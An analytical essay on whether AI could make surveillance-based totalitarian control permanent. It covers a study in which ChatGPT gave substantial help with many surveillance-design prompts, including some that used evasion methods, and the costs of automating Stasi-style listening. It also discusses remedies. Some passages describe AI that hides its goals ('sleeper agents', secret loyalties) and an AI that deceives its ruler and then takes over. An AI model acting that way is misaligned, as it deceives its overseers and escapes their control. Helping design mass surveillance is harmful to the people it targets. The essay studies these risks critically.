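ChatGPT gave substantial help with 73 of the 110 prompts, or 66%. It helped with 40 of the 55 prompts that used methods of evasion and, more importantly, with 33 of the 55 plain requests, which used none. The difference does not measure how well those methods work, because the two sets of prompts asked for different things.

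The model was most willing to help with designs that combined several kinds of surveillance. Hussain thinks it failed to recognise that combining abilities that seem harmless separately increases the danger. Anthropic's example of purchased records also depends on this kind of combination.

The 66% figure applies to this set of prompts, not to surveillance requests in general. Hussain explains that the researchers wanted to show what ChatGPT could produce and developed the prompts by trial and error on the model itself. They submitted each plain request only once, so a repeat might have produced a different result. The categories are also so small that one more refusal would have lowered the cross-cutting figure from 92% to 83%.

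One person made the official judgments. Two AI models judged the same answers and agreed with that person between 84.5% and 95.5% of the time. One of the models, Claude, had also helped write the prompts. OpenAI does not tell users of the public website exactly which version they are using, so nobody can repeat the test precisely, and later versions may behave differently.

Some of the requests also had innocent uses. A city may want a camera network to manage traffic, and many phones use face recognition to unlock. If each answer is scored only as help or no help, a general description of such a system gets the same score as a detailed plan for spying on activists. A model that refused everything in the infrastructure category would refuse many engineers with ordinary jobs.

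Anthropic could not monitor the Pentagon for misuse the way OpenAI can monitor ChatGPT users. In February 2025, OpenAI reported banning accounts it linked to China that had used ChatGPT to debug a tool for finding protests on social media and reporting them to the Chinese authorities. OpenAI could detect and ban these users because they had typed their requests into its own service.

The study did not compare ChatGPT's answers with what a web search would have found. Hussain accepts that much of the information is already public and that a skilled engineer could probably manage without the model. A state with few engineers might gain more from a model that puts the information together and answers its questions. A rich police state could hire people instead. Police in Xinjiang were already using their platform in 2017, five years before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

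## The argument that AI could make total control permanent

Some researchers argue that AI could remove the weaknesses that brought down past tyrannies, so a ruler who gained total control might never lose it. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* defines a totalitarian regime as one that forces its entire population into complete subservience, and calls it stable if it keeps power for centuries or millennia. No regime has come close to this, so the argument is speculative.

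### How tyrannies have ended

The first premise, set out by 80,000 Hours, is that three forces have ended totalitarian regimes. The first is foreign armies, which defeated Nazi Germany after 12 years in power and Cambodia's Khmer Rouge after four. The second is resistance at home, from the public or from rivals within the elite, which has undermined other regimes. The third is succession, when a dictator dies or steps down and the next leader relaxes the system or loses control of it. The Soviet Union, for example, collapsed a few years after Mikhail Gorbachev took over.

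The economist Bryan Caplan examined this history long before modern AI, in *The totalitarian threat* (2008). In extracts published by Econlib (2005), he asks whether such regimes were short-lived by nature or by luck. He thinks the answer depends mainly on succession. A totalitarian state with freer neighbours must expose its future leaders to foreign ideas or fall badly behind, and those ideas weaken their faith in the system. A world government would have no neighbours to keep up with, so Caplan considers it the great political danger.

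North Korea complicates this premise. The Kim family has ruled for more than 75 years and kept power through two successions without advanced AI. This makes a very long tyranny more plausible, but it also shows that AI is not necessary for one.

### Replacing the people who obey

The second premise is that rulers depend on other people. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from the research organisation Forethought, points out that even dictators need soldiers, civil servants and a workforce, which spreads power through society. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay published a month before the Pentagon's deadline, Amodei adds that people often have limits on how inhumane they are willing to be. They may refuse a ruler's orders that go beyond those limits.

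The third premise is that AI could do these people's work without refusing. Forethought describes how this might happen without anyone planning a dictatorship. During a crisis with a rival power, a government rushes to replace soldiers with robots. Engineers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody decides which takes priority when the two conflict. When the head of state later gives an illegal order, some of the robots obey it. After a coup, the new ruler could replace even the people who had helped.

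Ordinary people would also lose their means of resistance. 80,000 Hours argues in its profile on power concentration that strikes and uprisings would be ineffective if machines did all the economic and military work. Amodei imagines millions or billions of armed drones, enough to follow every citizen. He also expects that a powerful AI could read a population's conversations and list everyone who disagrees with the government, including people who have never said so. Current systems fall far short of this, since people steer the drones in Haiti and make the arrests in Xinjiang.

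The last premise is that AI would also deal with foreign enemies and succession. A state with much better AI than its rivals might conquer them or frighten them into submission. A dictator could also order an AI to pursue the same goals after the dictator's death. 80,000 Hours suggests that the AI could use error-correcting software, keep many copies of itself and move to new hardware as the old wore out.

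This would preserve the AI's instructions, including any mistakes in them. A dictator could not foresee everything that might happen over 1,000 years, so an AI that followed the instructions rigidly would eventually face situations they did not cover. An AI that was free to interpret the instructions might drift away from what the dictator wanted.

Bostrom suggested that a ruler with an AI police force would have less reason for mass killing. 80,000 Hours similarly suggests that a ruler who could never lose power would have less reason to use torture, though it does not find this very reassuring. Totalitarian governments killed more than 100 million civilians in the 20th century. However, Caplan thinks only a small fraction of their brutality was necessary to stay in power, and that most of it was meant to turn ordinary people into willing servants. A secure ruler with the same ambition would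 have even less reason to hold back.

### What the Stasi's work would cost today

The Stasi, East Germany's secret police, shows how many people this kind of surveillance used to take. In 1989, when the country had about 16.4 million inhabitants, the Stasi employed about 91,000 people full time and had around 180,000 unofficial informers, who reported on colleagues, neighbours and sometimes relatives. Together, employees and informers made up about one in 60 inhabitants.

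Even so, the Stasi could have heard only a little of what people said. If all 271,000 had listened for eight hours a day, they would have covered about 2.2 million hours each day, or eight minutes per inhabitant. The real figure was lower because many did other work, and most informers had ordinary jobs.

Software could cover the same eight minutes cheaply. Suppose transcribing an hour of speech costs one cent; McKenzie, in *Cheap cognition and the end of practical obscurity, with Garrison Lovely*, puts the cost of transcribing any podcast at approximately nothing. An hour of steady talk contains about 9,000 words, or 12,000 tokens, the word fragments that language models process. At a price of $0.10 per million tokens, having a model read that hour would cost about a tenth of a cent. Covering eight minutes per inhabitant would then cost about $24,000 a day, or $9 million a year. If the Stasi's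 employees earned $40,000 a year each, their pay alone would come to $3.6 billion a year.

A modern Stasi could go beyond eight minutes. If everyone wore a microphone that picked up four hours of talk a day, processing all of it would cost about $270 million a year, or $16 per person. The most capable models cost much more to use, but even if reading cost 100 times as much, the total would be $3.1 billion, still less than the employees' pay. These figures exclude the devices, the network and storage.

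The price of $0.10 comes from an estimate for video. Patel (2026), in *The most important question nobody's asking about AI*, calculated that a model could examine one frame every ten seconds from each of 100 million American cameras for about $30 billion a year. Patel expects the cost to fall tenfold each year, which would bring it to $300 million after two years. The $300 million figure depends on that trend continuing, and the government would still have to get the footage from the cameras' owners.

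Besides listening, informers won people's trust, asked them questions and made them suspicious of each other. A microphone can do none of these other things, though a chatbot posing as a friend could do some of them.

East Germany's fall suggests that a shortage of information was not its main weakness. On 9 October 1989, about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig. The security forces were ready to stop them but did not, and Soviet troops stayed in their barracks. The Berlin Wall opened a month later. Better surveillance might not have changed what happened that evening, but machines that would fire on command might have. This supports Forethought's and Amodei's emphasis on replacing human enforcers. Better interpretation may still help a government, but in the Chinese study of protest it weakened the effect of conditions that favour unrest by only about a quarter.

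### How likely is it?

80,000 Hours multiplies three guesses about roughly the next century. It gives a 25% chance that technology will make permanent rule possible, a 25% chance that someone will then try to achieve it, and a 5% chance that the attempt will succeed:

0.25 × 0.25 × 0.05 ≈ 0.003

The result is about 0.3%, or one in 330, but 80,000 Hours says it is very uncertain about all three numbers and invites readers to try their own.

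The first guess looks low after the recent progress in AI. In a later essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei notes that models now write most of the code at the big AI companies, though four years earlier they could hardly write a sensible line. Raising the first guess to 75% would bring the total to 0.9%. The third guess leaves even more room for disagreement. It is low partly because 80,000 Hours expects the rest of the world to resist. If the chance of success were 50%, the total would be about 3%.

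Caplan estimates a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next 1,000 years and last at least 1,000 more. His published reasoning concerns politics and genetics more than AI. According to an extract on Econlib, he thinks a regime might defend itself with genetic tests instead of searching for sceptical thoughts. If such tests became cheap and accurate, he would raise his estimate to 10% under extensive government regulation but lower it to 3% if people kept their reproductive freedom.

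The number of countries affects Caplan's estimate much more. His estimate is 0.1% if the number does not fall and 25% if only one country is left. If those were the only two possibilities, his overall figure of 5% would imply about a 20% chance of a single world state. Caplan does not want anyone to panic over these numbers, and he wrote on Econlib (2008) that he had never lost a night's sleep over the idea that efforts to prevent other disasters might lead to totalitarianism.

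Caplan's 5% over 1,000 years averages about 0.5% a century, close to the 0.3% from 80,000 Hours. The agreement means little because the estimates cover different events. Caplan counts only a world government, while 80,000 Hours also includes permanent control of a single large country. Neither Forethought's piece nor the 80,000 Hours profile on power concentration gives an overall probability. They are not independent opinions, since Rose Hadshar co-wrote Forethought's piece and wrote the profile.

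A regime could last much longer than past ones without being invulnerable. If it has the same chance *h* of falling each year, its chance of surviving *t* years is (1 − *h*)ᵗ. With *h* at 2%, it has a 13% chance of lasting a century and almost no chance of lasting 1,000 years. If AI reduced *h* to 0.2%, those chances would rise to 82% and about 14%. For a 50% chance of lasting 1,000 years, *h* would have to be about 0.07%. Even if AI fell well short of making a tyranny permanent, several generations could therefore live under it.

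### Lasting control without a dictator

Schneier on Security describes how control could become permanent even without an immortal regime. Many people once considered same-sex relationships and cannabis use immoral, then came to see them as moral while they were still illegal, and legalization followed. Before the law changed, some people had to break it so that others could see the behavior did no harm. If AI detected and punished every violation, few people would take that risk, and the essay concludes that social progress would become impossible. It quotes Larry Ellison of the software company Oracle, who expects that "citizens will be on their best behavior" when machines constantly record and report them.

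"Impossible" is too strong for a democracy, where people can campaign against a law without breaking it and a new government can stop enforcing it. The argument is more convincing for a state that also punishes people for campaigning.

Systems can also outlast the reason for introducing them. Moscow presented Sfera, its face recognition system for the metro, as a convenient way to pay fares. Sania and colleagues report that by 2022 it had led to the detention of 141 residents for protesting, and that police also arrested past protesters ahead of major holidays. They emphasise that none of this depends on highly capable AI, so they treat AI-enabled authoritarianism as a present problem.

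Only one of the six systems studied has officially closed. Amsterdam dropped SlimmeCheck, which looked for welfare fraud, after bias audits and tests showing that it performed worse than the existing method. Lavender is reportedly no longer in use, and the other four are expanding. One of them, Flock Safety's network of American number plate cameras, covers more than 6,000 cities. Its customers include businesses and homeowners' associations, so no single official can switch it off. Six cases are too few to estimate how often such systems end, but Amsterdam's decision shows that a government can abandon one when it has published evidence of failure.

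### If the AI itself holds control

The argument so far depends on the AI obeying a person. Forethought also considers a ruler who takes power with an AI that only pretends to share the ruler's aims. The coup might succeed for a while, until the AI took over. 80,000 Hours ranks a takeover by power-seeking AI as the world's most pressing problem.

An AI in control would have no natural lifespan, so people could not wait for a more humane successor. It might also have no use for people, whereas a human tyrant wants subjects. But this version of the argument also assumes that the AI develops aims of its own and hides them from its makers. Better methods for making AI obedient would reduce this danger, but they could also give a human ruler a more reliable army. Forethought therefore expects a risk of coups whether or not engineers learn to control AI's aims.

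Wearables would probably matter little to such an AI. If it already ran the army and the economy, private criticism of the government would not threaten it. People who could build a rival AI or cut off its electricity still could, so watching data centres, chip factories and power stations would be more useful than listening to everyone. Private recordings could matter earlier, while the AI still depended on people and might use the recordings to blackmail or persuade them.

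### Frightened subjects, hackers and rivals

Dictators have often been badly informed because people are afraid to tell them the truth. Officials report success and informers invent plots. Officers in Xinjiang reportedly invented extremists to meet arrest quotas. In Econlib's *The Theory and Practice of Oligarchical Collectivism Book Club Commentary Part 6*, Caplan agrees that George Orwell's Thought Police are implausibly efficient and adds that real totalitarian regimes heavily persecute even their loyal followers.

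Amodei would answer that a powerful AI could detect disloyalty that people never express. The AI's guesses would be hard to test in a terrorised country, because developers would have few honest answers to compare them with. But a ruler with obedient machines might not care whether the guesses were right. Mistaken arrests are dangerous for a dictator when they frighten the officers who keep the dictator in power, and machines that replaced those officers would remove that danger. Bad information could then make the regime crueller without weakening its hold on power, though it would still damage the economy.

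Central control also gives attackers a single target. Forethought warns that someone with a large lead in hacking could seize an army's robots. A company's chief executive could also secretly order AI staff to build a hidden loyalty into the next generation of models, which would pass it on to the generation after that. Researchers have demonstrated "sleeper agents", models that hide their goals until they can act on them. A ruler could therefore never be certain whom the army would obey.

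This is a good reason to doubt that any one ruler would be safe forever, but it gives the population less hope. A minister who stole the controls would take over working cameras and drones, and people would live under the same system unless the minister happened to be a reformer like Gorbachev.

Foreign rivals could also survive. Amodei doubts that nuclear weapons would reliably protect them, because a powerful AI might be able to locate their submarines or disrupt their warning satellites. Even if several powers balanced one another, each could repress its own population, as the three superstates do in *Nineteen Eighty-Four*.

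This reply covers rivals only as military opponents, but free countries also take in exiles and show people another way to live. Caplan's dilemma would remain as long as a regime needed educated people who knew what foreigners were doing. AI could weaken the dilemma by doing their research for them. A freer rival might still build better AI, so Caplan's very low estimate for a world of many countries is reasonable. But that estimate concerns a world government, so it is little help in judging whether one country could remain a tyranny.

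The argument does not depend on wearables. In the Anthropic case, employees of OpenAI and Google told the court that the devices and data streams for mass surveillance already exist. Their brief, quoted in *I want the deal that the US government got*, gives a figure of about 70 million surveillance cameras in the United States in 2018. Governments also hold records that nobody has time to read. McKenzie gives the example of FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crimes office, which receives about four million reports of suspicious activity a year and reads almost none of them.

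Wearables would mainly add private conversation to what a state can monitor. Most street cameras do not record what people say, and a phone's microphone is usually off. People plan strikes and complain about the government in kitchens and break rooms, where a pendant could record them. Those recordings would help a ruler stop resistance early, but a ruler with an obedient robot army could probably suppress it without them.

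### Breaking the chain

None of these papers proposes banning wearables, which makes sense if cameras and phones could provide most of what wearables do. The remedies they propose apply to the other four links.

Amodei wants to limit access by closing the loophole that lets American agencies buy personal data for bulk analysis. Sania and colleagues recommend strict rules on how agencies share data and fixed limits on how long they keep it. 80,000 Hours suggests developing encryption and other technologies that protect individuals, but acknowledges that criminals could use them too. Legal limits work best on a government that still obeys its courts. Encryption could help under one that doesn't, but not if the device recorded a conversation before encrypting it.

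Schneier on Security supports a ban on face recognition, which would restrict how surveillance data is interpreted. Amodei would support a law, or even a constitutional amendment, against AI-powered mass surveillance in the United States. He thinks the government could probably record every conversation on public streets without violating the current Constitution.

Amodei's main remedy for China is to stop selling it advanced chips and the tools to make them. Anthropic would benefit from this policy because it competes with Chinese developers. The policy might delay the most powerful AI, but it probably wouldn't stop a state from transcribing speech, which needs only cheap models, judging by the Stasi calculation. Amodei also wants democracies to arm themselves with AI. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* calls this reasoning strange, because Amodei himself says that the Chinese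 people are the likeliest victims of their government's AI. Amodei concedes that democracies could turn the same tools on their own citizens.

Amodei proposes giving anyone facing legal or regulatory action access to AI at least as capable as the government's. This could help someone contest a deportation or a fine, but not the mechanic at the depot gate, who never gets a hearing. Sania and colleagues want officials to set minimum performance standards before testing a system, so that they have clear grounds to cancel it if it fails.

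If human refusal is the main protection, as the argument holds, the proposals on enforcement matter most. Amodei would ban fully autonomous weapons inside the United States, including for police. Weapons used abroad would have to respond to court orders, and a legal panel might control an off switch. Forethought wants developers to train AI to follow the law and to check it for secret loyalties. It also wants armed forces to buy from several suppliers and to prevent any one person from commanding enough AI systems to stage a coup.

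Buying military robots from several suppliers could make a coup harder or easier. Suppose an army buys equal numbers of robots from three companies, and each company's robots have an independent 10% chance of being secretly loyal to a plotter. The plotter then has a 2.8% chance of controlling at least two of the three groups, compared with a 10% chance of controlling the whole army if it had a single supplier. But the chance of controlling at least one group is 27%, and Forethought notes that a few battalions have been enough for past coups when other forces stayed out of the way. Using several suppliers therefore helps only if the other robots would fight the plotter's robots.

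Some remedies could also help someone seize power. 80,000 Hours warns that closer government oversight might stop a company from seizing power but make it easier for officials to do so. Caplan has the same worry about a world government set up to prevent catastrophes. His warning is relevant to the stronger global governance that Bostrom discussed alongside the freedom tag, though Bostrom did not recommend either.

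A determined leader could also repeal many of these rules. Forethought accepts this but argues that some safeguards would be hard for one person to remove, and that leaders may never consider a coup unless they see a clear opportunity. It wants the safeguards in place before AI can meaningfully help with a coup, while a leader would still need other people's cooperation to remove them.
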